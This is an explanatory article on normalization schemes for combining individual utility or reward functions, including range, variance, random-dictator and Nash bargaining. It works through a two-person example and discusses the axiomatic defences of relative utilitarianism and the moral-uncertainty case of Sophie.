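# Normalization schemes for combining individual utility or reward functions

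## Why the choice of scale decides the outcome

A normalization scheme is a rule for putting different people's preferences on one numerical scale, so that a group can add up the numbers and choose the option with the highest total. Economists and decision theorists describe what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns numbers to options so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. A normalization scheme is needed because these numbers have no natural unit. If one traveller's utility function puts the train 20 points above the bus and another's puts it 10 points above, nobody can conclude that the first traveller cares twice as much, because a point in one function has no connection with a point in the other.

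To claim that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's is to make an interpersonal comparison of utility. Anyone who adds utilities across people makes such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly. A utilitarian needs them to rank social policies. An election in which voters score candidates from 0 to 10 also makes one, since every voter gets the same ten points however much the result matters to them. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord) calls the problem of combining several moral theories formally analogous. Combining several reward functions raises an analogous problem too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that common ways of training AI systems use these numerical scores to model human preferences.

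### What preferences over gambles settle

Suppose that Ann and Bob must choose one of six options, P to U. Ann likes P best and R, S and T equally least. We can measure how much she likes Q by offering her a choice between Q for certain and a gamble that yields P with probability p and R otherwise. She takes the gamble when p is close to 1 and Q when p is close to 0. Suppose she is indifferent at p = 0.75. If P has utility 100 and R has utility 0, then Q must have utility 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 = 75. The same procedure gives a utility for each of the other options.

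The sum just computed, each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, is the gamble's expected utility. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states that if a person's preferences satisfy four axioms, outcomes can be assigned utilities so that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. In the usual version, the person can compare any two gambles, compares them transitively, does not reverse a preference when both gambles are mixed in the same proportion with a third, and thinks a low enough probability can offset any outcome, however good or bad.

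The values 100 and 0 were arbitrary. If Ann's scale had run from 3 to 7, the same indifference would have put Q at 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 6, and the new numbers would predict her choices just as well. In general, if u represents a person's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b. The expected value of au + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so the order of all gambles stays the same. No other transformation preserves the order of every gamble. Ann's preferences do determine the ratios between gaps in utility. The step from Q up to P is a third of the step from R up to Q on any scale that represents her preferences.

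The same procedure gives Bob's numbers, and his scale, too, runs here from 0 to 100.

| Option | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 40 |
| Q | 75 | 60 |
| R | 0 | 100 |
| S | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 50 |
| U | 75 | 50 |

Adding the two columns gives P the highest total, with 140 against 135 for Q and 100 for R. The constant b has no effect on this ranking, because raising all of Ann's numbers by 50 raises every option's total by 50. Changing the multiplier a, however, can change which option wins. Multiplying Ann's numbers by two thirds puts Q first, with 110 against 106.7 for P. Halving her original numbers puts R first, with 100 against 97.5 for Q. All three versions of her column describe the same preferences.

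Only the ratio between the two scales affects the outcome, so let r be Bob's weight relative to Ann's, meaning that one of Bob's points counts as much as r of Ann's. The totals are then 100 + 40r for P, 75 + 60r for Q and 100r for R. P beats Q when 20r is less than 25, which means r is below 1.25. Q beats R when 40r is less than 75, which means r is below 1.875. P therefore wins when r is below 1.25, Q wins when r is between 1.25 and 1.875, and R wins when r is above 1.875.

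Q wins for an interval of r values only because it is a good enough compromise between P and R. Ann values Q at 75, the same as a gamble with a 75% chance of P and a 25% chance of R. Bob values that gamble at 55 and Q at 60. If he valued Q below 55, it would not win for any value of r.

### Unanimity and the missing weights

The best-known reason for adding utilities, rather than combining them in some other way, is a theorem from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The theorem applies when each person and the group as a whole rank gambles in line with expected utility theory. The group must also respect unanimity, which means that it ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever everyone finds it at least as good, and strictly higher if someone also strictly prefers it. Under these conditions,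 the group must rank gambles by a weighted sum of the individual utilities, but the theorem does not determine the weights.

Harsanyi's assumptions leave the weights open because any positive weights satisfy them. In the example, unanimity rules out S, T and U, because Ann and Bob both prefer P to S and Q to T, and Q is as good as U for Ann and better for Bob. Unanimity can't decide among P, Q and R, because any switch between them benefits one person and harms the other. The group could therefore choose any of these three and still satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

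In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Hilary Greaves states Harsanyi's theorem without explicit weights. In her version, an unweighted sum represents the group's ranking, provided that one selects the appropriate utility function for each person out of the many that fit. Selecting the functions still amounts to selecting the weights, because doubling Bob's utility function has the same effect on the sum as giving Bob a weight of 2. Greaves accepts the resulting criticism that Harsanyi's argument supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Even if Ann's and Bob's well-being could be compared on a common scale, the theorem would still allow the group to count a unit of Bob's well-being three times as heavily as a unit of Ann's.

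A normalization determines r, which the theorem leaves open, by applying the same rule to everyone to select one utility function for each person.

### The schemes

Nearly all the schemes work in the same way. Each takes some measure s of how far apart a person's utilities lie, and divides the person's utility function by s, so that afterwards s equals 1 for everyone. The measure has to grow in proportion to the numbers: if Ann's utilities had been twice as large to begin with, her s would have been twice as large too, and the division would cancel the difference. This is how a scheme reaches a result that does not depend on the arbitrary unit in which anyone started. In the example r is simply Ann's s divided by Bob's. (Someone who is indifferent among all the options would have an s of zero on most of these measures. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such a function as it is, since it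 cannot affect the choice.)

Here u is a person's utility function, n is the number of options, and m is the average of u over all n options, weighted equally. Changing the list of options or giving them unequal probabilities would change many of the figures below.

The oldest and simplest scheme is range normalization, also known as the zero-one rule:

s = max u − min u

Everyone's distance from worst option to best becomes the same. The rule of choosing the option with the highest sum of range-normalized utilities is what Karni and Weymark, like other economists, call relative utilitarianism. Two relatives of range normalization replace one end of the range with the average. Mean-max normalization uses

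s = max u − m

and mean-min normalization uses

s = m − min u.

Mean-min and mean-max normalization were both first raised to argue that the zero-one rule is not uniquely fair. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli each named an alternative that looked about as symmetrical. Sen's gives the worst option 0 and makes each person's utilities add up to 1, which is equivalent to mean-min normalization when the number of options is fixed. Sepielli asked why one should not equalize the mean and the maximum across utility functions instead. Armstrong, in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, takes the mean-max version more seriously. If the average represents the result of choosing at random, then the distance from the average to the best option is the distance that an agent with that utility function would try to cover. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* also interprets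 this distance as the amount of utility that an agent ignorant of its own preferences would give up to learn them, since without that knowledge it could only choose at random.

A second group of measures draws on every option, including those in the middle. Variance normalization uses the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

s = √[ (1/n) Σ (u(x) − m)² ]

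The divisor is the standard deviation and not the variance, because the variance grows with the square of the unit and would not cancel it. Statisticians use the same device, under the name of z-scores, to compare quantities that have no common unit. Mean-difference normalization takes the gap between every two options and averages the gaps:

s = average of |u(x) − u(y)| over all pairs of options x and y

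Median-deviation normalization, which its inventors abbreviate to MADAM, averages the distances from the median:

s = (1/n) Σ |u(x) − median of u|

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues introduced all three as new proposals, and they prefer variance.

*Normalising utility as willingness to pay (2019)* explains what several of these formulas equalize using a game with two possible outcomes, in which a player can give up some utility elsewhere to switch from one outcome to the other. The largest sacrifice the player would accept becomes the unit. For range normalization, the switch is from the choice of the player's worst enemy to the player's own choice. For mean-max, it is from a random choice to the player's own, and for mean-min, from the enemy's choice to a random one. For mean-difference, two outcomes are drawn at random, and the player gives up utility to get the better one instead of the worse.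 Variance normalization can't be interpreted this way because it squares the distances, so it needs a different justification.

Two further schemes bring in information from outside a person's own column of the table. Marginal-value normalization sets the scale by some resource, most naturally money. With w for what a person now owns,

s = u(w + $100) − u(w)

so that an extra hundred dollars counts for the same whoever receives it. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested this, with one dollar as the unit, as a way to keep the scale from depending on remote possibilities such as the worst thing that could happen. Its figures cannot come from the six options alone. Suppose, for the example, that an extra $100 is worth 4 points to Ann and 1 point to Bob.

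The other scheme measures each person's best option against a lottery over who gets to decide. *Best utility normalisation method to date? (2019)* proposes it as a repair to mean-max normalization, whose random choice may land on options that nobody would ever want. A "random dictator" always carries out somebody's favourite. With N people, and x₁ to x_N for their favourite options,

s = max u − (1/N) [u(x₁) + … + u(x_N)]

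Here Ann's scale depends partly on what Bob wants, which is true of none of the measures above.

The bargaining solution of the mathematician John Nash does without a scale. It starts from a fallback outcome d, the result if the parties fail to agree, and selects the option that maximizes the product of their gains:

(u_Ann(x) − u_Ann(d)) × (u_Bob(x) − u_Bob(d))

Doubling Ann's numbers doubles the product for every option, so the order stays the same and no one has to choose a weight. The subtraction removes any constant b. The method requires choosing d instead.

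### Nine rules applied to Ann and Bob

Range normalization is the simplest to compute. Ann's and Bob's utilities both run from 0 to 100, so r = 100/100 = 1, and P wins with 140 points against Q's 135. The value 1 has no special significance, since it depends on the scales on which the two columns happened to start. If Bob's column had run from 0 to 10, r under every scheme and the thresholds of 1.25 and 1.875 would all be ten times as large, so each scheme would still select the same option.

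Variance normalization divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation. Ann's mean is 250/6 = 41.7. Her distances from it are 58.3 for P, 33.3 for Q and U, and 41.7 for R, S and T. The squared distances sum to 10,833 and average 1,805.6, which gives a standard deviation of 42.5. Bob's mean is 50, and his distances are 10 for P and Q, 50 for R and S, and 0 for T and U. His squared distances sum to 5,200 and average 866.7, which gives a standard deviation of 29.4. Hence r = 42.5/29.4 = 1.44. After normalization, P is worth 2.35 to Ann and 1.36 to Bob, for a total of 3.71. Q wins narrowly with a total of 1.77 + 2.04 = 3.80, while R totals 3.40.

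Marginal value gives the most lopsided result. Ann's points are divided by 4 and Bob's stay the same, so r = 4/1 = 4. P is worth 25 + 40 = 65, Q is worth 18.75 + 60 = 78.75, and R is worth 100, all of it to Bob. The scheme reduces Ann's influence because money matters more to her than to Bob, relative to the six options.

The remaining figures are calculated in the same way. Across the fifteen pairs of options, Ann's gaps total 800 and Bob's total 560. Ann's distances from her median of 37.5 total 250, and Bob's distances from his median of 50 total 120. A random dictator would choose P or R with equal probability, which is worth 50 to Ann, 50 less than her best option, and 70 to Bob, 30 less than his.

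| Scheme | Ann's s | Bob's s | r | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-min | 41.7 | 50 | 0.83 | P |
| Range | 100 | 100 | 1 | P |
| Mean-max | 58.3 | 50 | 1.17 | P |
| Mean-difference | 53.3 | 37.3 | 1.43 | Q |
| Variance | 42.5 | 29.4 | 1.44 | Q |
| Random dictator | 50 | 30 | 1.67 | Q |
| Median-deviation | 41.7 | 20 | 2.08 | R |
| Marginal value | 4 | 1 | 4 | R |
| Nash product, measured from S | – | – | – | Q |

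The last row uses S as the fallback. Both people give S 0, so each person's gain from an option equals the value they give it. The product of gains is 4,000 for P, 4,500 for Q and 3,750 for U. It is zero for R and T because Ann gains nothing from either.

### Why the schemes part

The disagreement comes mainly from how each person's utilities are distributed. Three options are worth nothing to Ann, and the other three are worth 75 or more. Bob places four of the six between 40 and 60, one far below, and one far above. The gap between the highest and lowest utility is the same for both, so range normalization, which depends only on that gap, treats Ann and Bob as having equal amounts at stake. But none of Ann's options comes within 33 points of her mean, while four of Bob's lie within 10 points of his. A measure of spread that also depends on the values in between is therefore larger for Ann,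 so normalization divides her utilities by more and gives Bob the greater weight.

How much greater depends on how heavily the measure counts extremes. Median-deviation adds up the distances without squaring them, and the two extreme options, R and S, account for 100 of Bob's total of 120. Variance squares the distances, so R and S account for 5,000 of his 5,200, and his spread is larger relative to Ann's. Range uses only the extremes. As the extremes count for more, r falls from 2.08 to 1.44 and then to 1, and the winner changes from R to Q to P.

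Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the same two patterns among moral theories. In a Bipolar theory, which resembles Ann, an act either violates someone's rights or does not, and acts within each class differ little in value. In an Outlier theory, which resembles Bob, most options are about equally good and a few are extremely good or bad. When they draw the two theories to scale under each scheme, range normalization gives the Bipolar theory the most weight and median-deviation gives it the least, with variance and mean-difference close together in between. The figures for Ann and Bob follow the same order.

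Mean-max and mean-min differ from each other for another reason. Ann has three options at the bottom of her range and only one at the top, so her mean is below the midpoint, farther from her best option than from her worst. Bob's mean is at the midpoint of his range. If Ann's preferences were reversed, the two schemes would swap their values of r, 0.83 and 1.17.

The random-dictator figure depends less on the shape of the columns and more on how badly each person does when the other decides. Ann loses 100 points if Bob's favourite goes ahead, and Bob loses 60 if Ann's does. With two people of equal standing, the scheme makes these losses equal, so the two favourites always tie. Here P and R tie, which lets Q, the compromise, beat both. The marginal-value figure doesn't depend on the six options at all, and r would still be 4 if Ann and Bob had exactly the same pattern of likes and dislikes.

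No positive r can select S, T or U, but they make up half of the entries in every mean, variance and median above. Without them, Ann would no longer have three options at the bottom, and several values of r would change.

The outcome in this example is sensitive to the choice of scheme because the options are close together. If Q were worth 90 to both people, it would be a far better compromise, beating P for any r above 0.2 and R for any r below 9. The change would also alter most of the measures of spread, but every scheme in the table would still give an r well inside those limits. Q would also have the highest Nash product, so it would win under all nine rules.

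## Range normalization and the case for equal distance from worst to best

Range normalization gave Ann and Bob equal weight and selected P. It also has more formal support than any other scheme in the table. Economists have produced several axiomatizations of relative utilitarianism, the rule of adding range-normalized utilities. Each one lists a set of conditions and proves that only this rule meets them all. Karni and Weymark (2024) list six earlier axiomatizations in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* and give their own, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) adds another.

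With only two options, the rule amounts to majority voting, because each person's favourite scores 1 and the other option scores 0. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, describes her version of the result as close to a generalization of Kenneth May's theorem on majority rule to larger sets of options. But variance normalization and the other measures of spread also reduce to majority voting in the two-option case, so a defence of equal ranges in particular has to come from cases with three or more options.

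### Weakening one of Arrow's conditions

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four conditions at once. The method must handle every combination of rankings, follow unanimous preferences, and give no single person the power to dictate the result. It must also satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the group's ranking of two options depends only on people's attitudes to those two. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, cite a proof by Amartya Sen that the impossibility remains when people rank gambles as well as options and their preferences fit expected utility theory.

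In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) escape the impossibility mainly by weakening Arrow's independence condition, so that the group no longer has to ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose Ann prefers P to Q and Bob prefers Q to P. If an observer may look only at these two options, gambles between them reveal nothing about strength of preference, because each person wants the highest possible chance of their favourite. Ann's gap between P and Q can be measured only by using a third option, such as R, for comparison.

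They keep a weaker condition, the independence of redundant alternatives. An option is redundant if there is a gamble over the other options that everyone finds exactly as good. The group's ranking of the remaining options must not depend on which gamble that is. In the table, T is redundant because both T and an even gamble between R and S are worth 0 to Ann and 50 to Bob. Suppose Bob comes to like T as much as R. Ann still values R, S and T equally, so T is still redundant. Nobody has changed their view of the other five options, so the condition requires the group to rank them as before.

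Range normalization meets this requirement, since Bob's utilities still run from 0 to 100 and P still wins. Variance normalization violates it, because Bob's standard deviation rises from 29.4 to 34.8 and his weight relative to Ann's falls from 1.44 to 1.22. The winner then changes from Q to P because of Bob's opinion of T, which could never win. Variance normalization counts T separately, although T offers nobody anything that a gamble between R and S does not. I think this is the best single argument for equal ranges.

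The remaining axioms are weaker. If everyone is indifferent among all the options, the group must be too, but it must not be indifferent in every case. If only one person has any preferences, the group must not adopt the reverse of them. Anonymity requires the group's ranking to stay the same when people exchange preferences, which is stronger than Arrow's ban on a dictator. A weak monotonicity axiom says, roughly, that support for an option should not count against it. The continuity axiom is intricate because relative utilitarianism fails the simple version. Börgers and Choo show the failure with three options that are worth 1, 0.5 + ε and 0 to one person and 0, 0.5 − 0.5ε and 1 to another. For any positive ε, the second option has the highest total, but at ε = 0 all three tie.

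Only one rule satisfies these axioms. They first imply Harsanyi's weighted sum, in which a person's weight could still depend on everybody's preferences. Monotonicity and continuity together make each weight depend only on that person's preferences. The redundancy condition then removes the influence on the weight of options between the best and the worst, and anonymity makes the weights equal. *Trying to understand Dhillon & Mertens's characterization of (normalized) range voting* restates the theorem for elections with at least three voters and five candidates, where the only system that satisfies the axioms is one in which every voter gives the maximum score to their favourite candidate and the minimum to their least favourite.

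Dhillon objects that continuity has no clear ethical meaning. Her own version drops it and extends unanimity to subgroups. If society divides into two parts and the combined preferences of each part favour an option, society must favour it too. That would be a more appealing foundation, but Börgers and Choo found errors in both the result and the proof she published in 1998, and do not know whether anyone can repair them.

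### Weights that a planner's choices reveal

Börgers and Choo give a shorter proof and restate the axioms as conditions on observable choices. They start with a planner who chooses among gambles for the group, knows everyone's preferences, and respects unanimity. The planner's choices then reveal how much weight each person gets.

Suppose the planner has to compare two gambles. The first is a coin flip between U and S. The second is a coin flip between T and a further gamble that yields R with probability x and S otherwise. Ann values the first gamble at 37.5 and the second at 0. Bob values the first at 25 and the second at 25 + 50x. Moving from the second to the first gives Ann 37.5 more points and Bob 50x fewer. If the planner is indifferent between the gambles when x = 0.75, the planner weights the two people's points equally. If the planner is instead indifferent when x = 0.375, then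 18.75 of Bob's points offset 37.5 of Ann's, so Bob's points get twice the weight.

Börgers and Choo call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution between two people. They measure each person's gain or loss as a shift of probability between that person's worst and best options. To ensure that every pair of people has such a ratio, they assume that for each person there are two gambles between which everyone else, but not that person, is indifferent. In the table, only Ann cares whether the outcome is T or U, and only Bob cares whether it is R or S.

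They add three conditions to unanimity:

- **Separability.** The ratio between Ann and Bob doesn't change when a third person, Carol, changes her preferences.
- **Invariance.** The ratio doesn't change when one person revises their opinion of a redundant option, as Bob did with T.
- **Anonymity.** Exchanging people's preferences exchanges their ratios in the same way. Because no two people in this framework ever have exactly the same preferences, Börgers and Choo state the condition for preferences that come arbitrarily close to an exchange.

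The proof begins with Harsanyi's weighted sum, applied to utilities that run from 0 to 1. The ratios of Ann's weight to Bob's, Bob's to Carol's, and Carol's to Ann's always multiply to 1. When Bob's preferences change, separability keeps the ratio between Carol and Ann fixed, so any changes in the other two ratios must cancel. The ratio between Bob and Carol doesn't depend on Ann's preferences, so the factor by which the ratio between Ann and Bob changes can't depend on them either. The same reasoning applies to everyone, so each person's weight is a function of that person's own preferences. The argument needs a third person because with two people there is only one ratio, and no others to constrain it.

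At this point variance normalization still qualifies. So does every scheme in the table that computes s from a person's own column, because dividing by s is one way of making the weight depend on the person's own preferences. Invariance is what rules these schemes out. It applies when everyone else is indifferent among three options and the remaining person changes their mind about the one in the middle. Since a person's weight does not depend on anyone else's preferences, the proof can give the others whatever preferences create this situation. It can then convert one person's utilities into almost any others by changing one option at a time, as long as some other option has utility 1 and another has utility 0 at every step. Five changes of this kind turn Ann's utilities into Bob's:

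| Option | Ann | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 (Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| U | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Invariance keeps Ann's weight the same at each step. By the end, her favourite has changed from P to R, and only S has kept its original value. The weight must therefore be a constant that does not depend on the person's preferences. Anonymity makes the constant the same for everyone.

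Dhillon remarks that her derivation starts without any interpersonal comparisons and ends with full ones, and that if she had to credit one axiom for this, it would be anonymity. But variance normalization treats people anonymously too. Anonymity ensures that the same rule applies to everyone, and the condition on redundant options makes that rule normalization by range. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) relies on a similar condition, "independence of redundant acts", where people also disagree about probabilities.

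Harsanyi's axioms alone would let a planner give very little weight to someone with supposedly bad taste, which invariance rules out, or extra weight to someone whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's, which separability rules out. Börgers and Choo aim to describe choices, not recommend them, so they take no position on whether a planner ought to accept these restrictions. Anyone who wants to recommend range normalization has to defend the conditions independently. The usual defence of invariance is that adding a redundant option does not change which utility combinations the group can reach, so it should not matter to someone who cares only about what people can get.

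### Impartiality between two people

Börgers and Choo's conditions compare the planner's choices across different sets of preferences. Karni and Weymark, like Harsanyi, use a single set, and they add one condition to his. If two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two gambles, and everyone else is indifferent, the group must be indifferent.

They define strength in terms of probability. For any gamble p, let Φ(p) be the probability at which a person is indifferent between p and a gamble that yields their best option with probability Φ(p) and their worst option otherwise. The strength of the person's preference for p over q is then

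Φ(p) − Φ(q)

Ann's preference for Q over R has strength 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, while Bob's for R over Q has strength 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Everybody's preference for their best option over their worst has strength 1 − 0 = 1, so the equality of ranges follows from the definition, before the impartiality condition is applied.

Harsanyi's theorem then gives a weighted sum of the Φ functions, with unknown weights. The two gambles from the planner's choice, with x = 0.75, give Ann and Bob opposed preferences that both have strength 0.375. Impartiality makes the group indifferent between the gambles, so 0.375 times Ann's weight must equal 0.375 times Bob's, and the weights are equal. In a larger group, Karni and Weymark construct a similar pair of gambles for every two people by mixing a pair of gambles that only one of them cares about with a pair that only the other cares about.

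The same proof would support variance normalization if strength were defined as the difference in utility divided by the person's standard deviation. Ann's and Bob's preferences between the two gambles would then be equally strong at x = 0.52 instead of 0.75, and impartiality would require the group to be indifferent there. The case for equal ranges therefore depends on how strength is defined. Karni and Weymark say that their definition is a normative judgement and offer three arguments for it, all of which they call contentious: a difference in probability is a natural measure of intensity, range-normalized utilities make gambles easy to evaluate, and two opposed claims of equal strength remain equal when both gambles are mixed with each other. Variance-normalized utilities also have the last two advantages.

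Karni and Weymark also appeal to the economist Lionel Robbins, who thought that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". This gives equal ranges a moral basis, but it fits some option sets better than others. Two people with the same capacity for well-being over a whole life can have very different amounts at stake in a choice of restaurant. (The philosopher Daniel Hausman goes further than Robbins and argues that the zero-one rule is the only possible comparison of preference strength.)

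In *Impartiality: Definition and Representation* (1998), Karni had reached the same rule by comparing how well off people are rather than how much they gain. He lets each person face a separate gamble and assumes that two people are equally well off if they have the same chance of getting their best outcome and otherwise get their worst. The observer must then be indifferent between giving Ann a 75% chance of her best outcome and Bob a 40% chance of his, and giving Ann 40% and Bob 75%. This requires Ann and Bob to have equal weights on the 0-to-1 scale.

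Uzi Segal's *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad* (2000) concerns lotteries over ways of dividing a bundle of resources, and varies the bundle while people's preferences stay fixed. Its title means that giving everything to one person is equally bad whoever that person is. If receiving everything is each person's best outcome and receiving nothing is their worst, this judgement implies that each person's weight times their range of utility must be the same. Someone who thinks one person would benefit far more from the resources than another has a reason to reject that judgement.

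### Lockhart's principle and Sophie's 1% credence

The best-known objection comes from the debate about moral uncertainty, where moral theories take the place of people. Someone unsure which theory is true can weight each theory by their credence (degree of belief) in it and choose the option with the highest expected choice-worthiness, where choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory. In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories to put the theories on one scale. In any situation, the principle gives every theory's best available action the same degree of rightness, and every theory's worst available action the same lower degree. If a theory finds all the actions equally right, they all count as maximally right.

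Cotton-Barratt and colleagues test range normalization on the case of Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory and 99% in a form of utilitarianism. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. The absolutist theory has two levels of value, and lying falls on the lower one. The utilitarian theory's scale runs from a lower limit equal to ten billion lives of agony to an upper limit equal to ten billion happy lives.

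If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, the utilitarian range is 20 billion lives. Saving a family of five is worth 5/20,000,000,000 of that range, or about 0.00000000025 after multiplying by Sophie's 0.99 credence in utilitarianism. Under the absolutist theory, lying loses the entire range, or 0.01 after multiplying by her credence in that theory. The loss is about 40 million times the gain, so Sophie must not lie. Lying would be right only if it saved more than about 200 million people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that the verdict would be the same if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

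The absolutist theory dominates because an ordinary decision spans its full range, while most of utilitarianism's range covers catastrophes that Sophie will never face. Range normalization does not account for how often the stakes are high under each theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it fails to give the two theories equal influence.

### What a defender can answer

Lockhart can answer this example because his principle rescales the theories in each situation. At the door, Sophie can either lie, which scores 1 on utilitarianism and 0 on absolutism, or tell the truth, which scores the reverse. Since her credence in utilitarianism is 0.99, lying scores 0.99 overall and telling the truth scores 0.01. The example is a problem only for a scale that covers all the decisions she might face.

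Rescaling within each decision has its own problems. If the lie would spare a stranger five minutes' wait instead of saving a family, the totals are still 0.99 and 0.01. A theory gets no extra weight in decisions that are more serious by its standards, and in a choice between two options the theory with more credence always wins. The method can also produce cyclic choices. Suppose Sophie has equal credence in three theories, which rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three theories rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so her choices between pairs form a cycle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every statistical scheme that rescales within each decision can produce such cycles.

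Another way to restrict the option set is to leave out dominated options. An option is dominated if another is better for one party and no worse for any other. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) bases its 0-to-1 scale on the undominated options only, and notes that relative utilitarianism is sensitive to adding or deleting dominated ones. In Ann and Bob's case, leaving out S, T and U makes P, at 40, Bob's worst option and shrinks his range from 100 to 60. His relative weight rises to 1.67, and Q wins instead of P. The restriction doesn't help Sophie, though. If all conceivable options count, one with ten billion happy lives and no wrongdoing is best on both theories and dominates everything else, which leaves no range to equalize. If only her two options at the door count, neither dominates the other, so the result is the same as Lockhart's.

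She could also limit the scale to outcomes she might realistically bring about. If these differed by at most 1,000 lives, the number she would have to save to justify a lie would fall from 200 million to about ten. That is more reasonable, but saving a family of five would still not justify lying. What she should do at the door would also depend on whether she might one day run a hospital or a government, since either would widen the utilitarian range.

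A defender might instead accept the verdict. On the absolutist theory, nothing Sophie could do is worse than lying, so perhaps a preference with two levels really is a strong one. But the theory gains influence by failing to distinguish between wrongs such as lying and murder. Suppose another theory also condemns lying but ranks murder as a thousand times worse. Murder now sets the bottom of the scale, and the difference between lying and not lying is only a thousandth of the range. With the same 1% credence in this theory, Sophie could lie to save about 200,000 people, rather than the 200 million required with the absolutist theory.

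The objection may also seem weaker when applied to people, who can have a claim to fair treatment that theories lack. Suppose that a night bus would benefit 99 residents of a street by 0.5% of their range each, and that the hundredth resident cares only about whether the bus passes her window. Range normalization gives the bus 0.495 points and her objection 1, so the bus does not run. Many people would welcome this protection if she has a severe sleep disorder. But her objection still scores 1 if she merely dislikes the colour of the bus, because she would accept the same gambles in both cases and range normalization uses no other information about her.

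## Variance normalization and the case for equal influence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think a scale should satisfy the principle of equal say, which holds that parties of equal standing should have equal influence on the outcome. Range normalization failed to equalize influence in Sophie's case, and they argue that variance normalization succeeds. Each person in a group has the same standing, while a moral theory's standing is the decision-maker's credence in it.

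Equal influence is meant to keep the normalization neutral about which theory is correct, and a careless choice of scale can easily destroy that neutrality. Suppose a decision-maker assumes that the stakes in a world with one inhabitant are the same under average and total utilitarianism. In the actual world of billions, a change in population can then matter enormously under total utilitarianism and hardly at all under average utilitarianism. She will nearly always follow total utilitarianism, even if she thinks average utilitarianism is much more likely to be true. If she instead assumes that the stakes are the same in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, she will nearly always follow average utilitarianism.

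The principle of equal influence does not determine a scale for each utility function until we specify how to measure influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two measures and derive variance normalization from each.

### Influence as distance from indifference

A uniform utility function, which gives every option the same number, has no effect on which option has the highest total. If we multiply Ann's utilities by 0.1, 0.01, and so on, they approach a uniform function and her influence approaches zero. The first measure of influence is therefore the distance from a party's scaled utilities to the nearest uniform function. By this measure, parties have equal influence when their distances are equal.

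With two options, A and B, each utility function is a point on a graph, with the utility of A on the horizontal axis and the utility of B on the vertical axis. The uniform functions, which give A and B equal utility, form a diagonal line. A party with utilities of −4 for A and 1 for B is 3.54 units from the diagonal, and one with utilities of 4 and 1 is 2.12 units from it. Dividing each party's utilities by its distance from the diagonal places both parties 1 unit away.

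With n options, a utility function is a point in n-dimensional space, and the uniform functions form the line of points (a, a, …, a). To find a utility function's distance to this line, we choose the a that minimizes the distance. The minimizing a depends on how we measure distance.

Ordinary straight-line distance, also called Euclidean distance, is

√[ Σ (u(x) − a)² ]

The sum of squares is smallest when a is the mean, because that is where its derivative with respect to a, −2 Σ (u(x) − a), is zero. The distance is then √n times the standard deviation, so making it the same for every utility function gives variance normalization.

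We could also add up the differences without squaring them:

Σ |u(x) − a|

If a increases slightly, the difference grows for every option below it and shrinks for every option above it. The sum of the differences is therefore smallest when equal numbers of options lie on either side of a, so a is the median. The distance is n times the average distance from the median, and equalizing it across utility functions gives median-deviation normalization.

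The third possibility is to count only the largest difference:

max |u(x) − a|

This is smallest when a is halfway between the best and worst options, where it equals half the range. Equalizing it gives range normalization. For Ann and Bob, the three distances select three different options:

| Distance | Nearest uniform value | Ann | Bob | r | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | Median | 250 | 120 | 2.08 | R |
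| Euclidean | Mean | 104.1 | 72.1 | 1.44 | Q |
| Largest difference | Midpoint of range | 50 | 50 | 1 | P |

The published proof equates Euclidean distance with the standard deviation, omitting the factor √n. This factor cancels out of r when everyone's scale comes from the same list of options, but the omission matters when a scale averages over decisions of different sizes. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally likely to face a decision with two options and one with eight. Ann's standard deviation is 3 in the small decision and 1 in the large one, and Bob's is 1 in the small and 3 in the large. Their average standard deviations are both 2, so r = 1. But their average Euclidean distances are 3.54 and 4.95, so r = 0.71. Bob gets less weight with Euclidean distance because his strong preferences arise where there are more options.

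Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that Euclidean distance "is not obviously correct" here and that this argument alone does not establish variance normalization. Euclidean distance belongs to an infinite family of distances, with the sum of absolute differences at one end and the largest difference at the other. Within this family, only Euclidean distance treats all directions equally, so rotating the space leaves every distance unchanged. They suggest that mathematical taste might lead someone to prefer it for this reason, or to prefer one of the ends.

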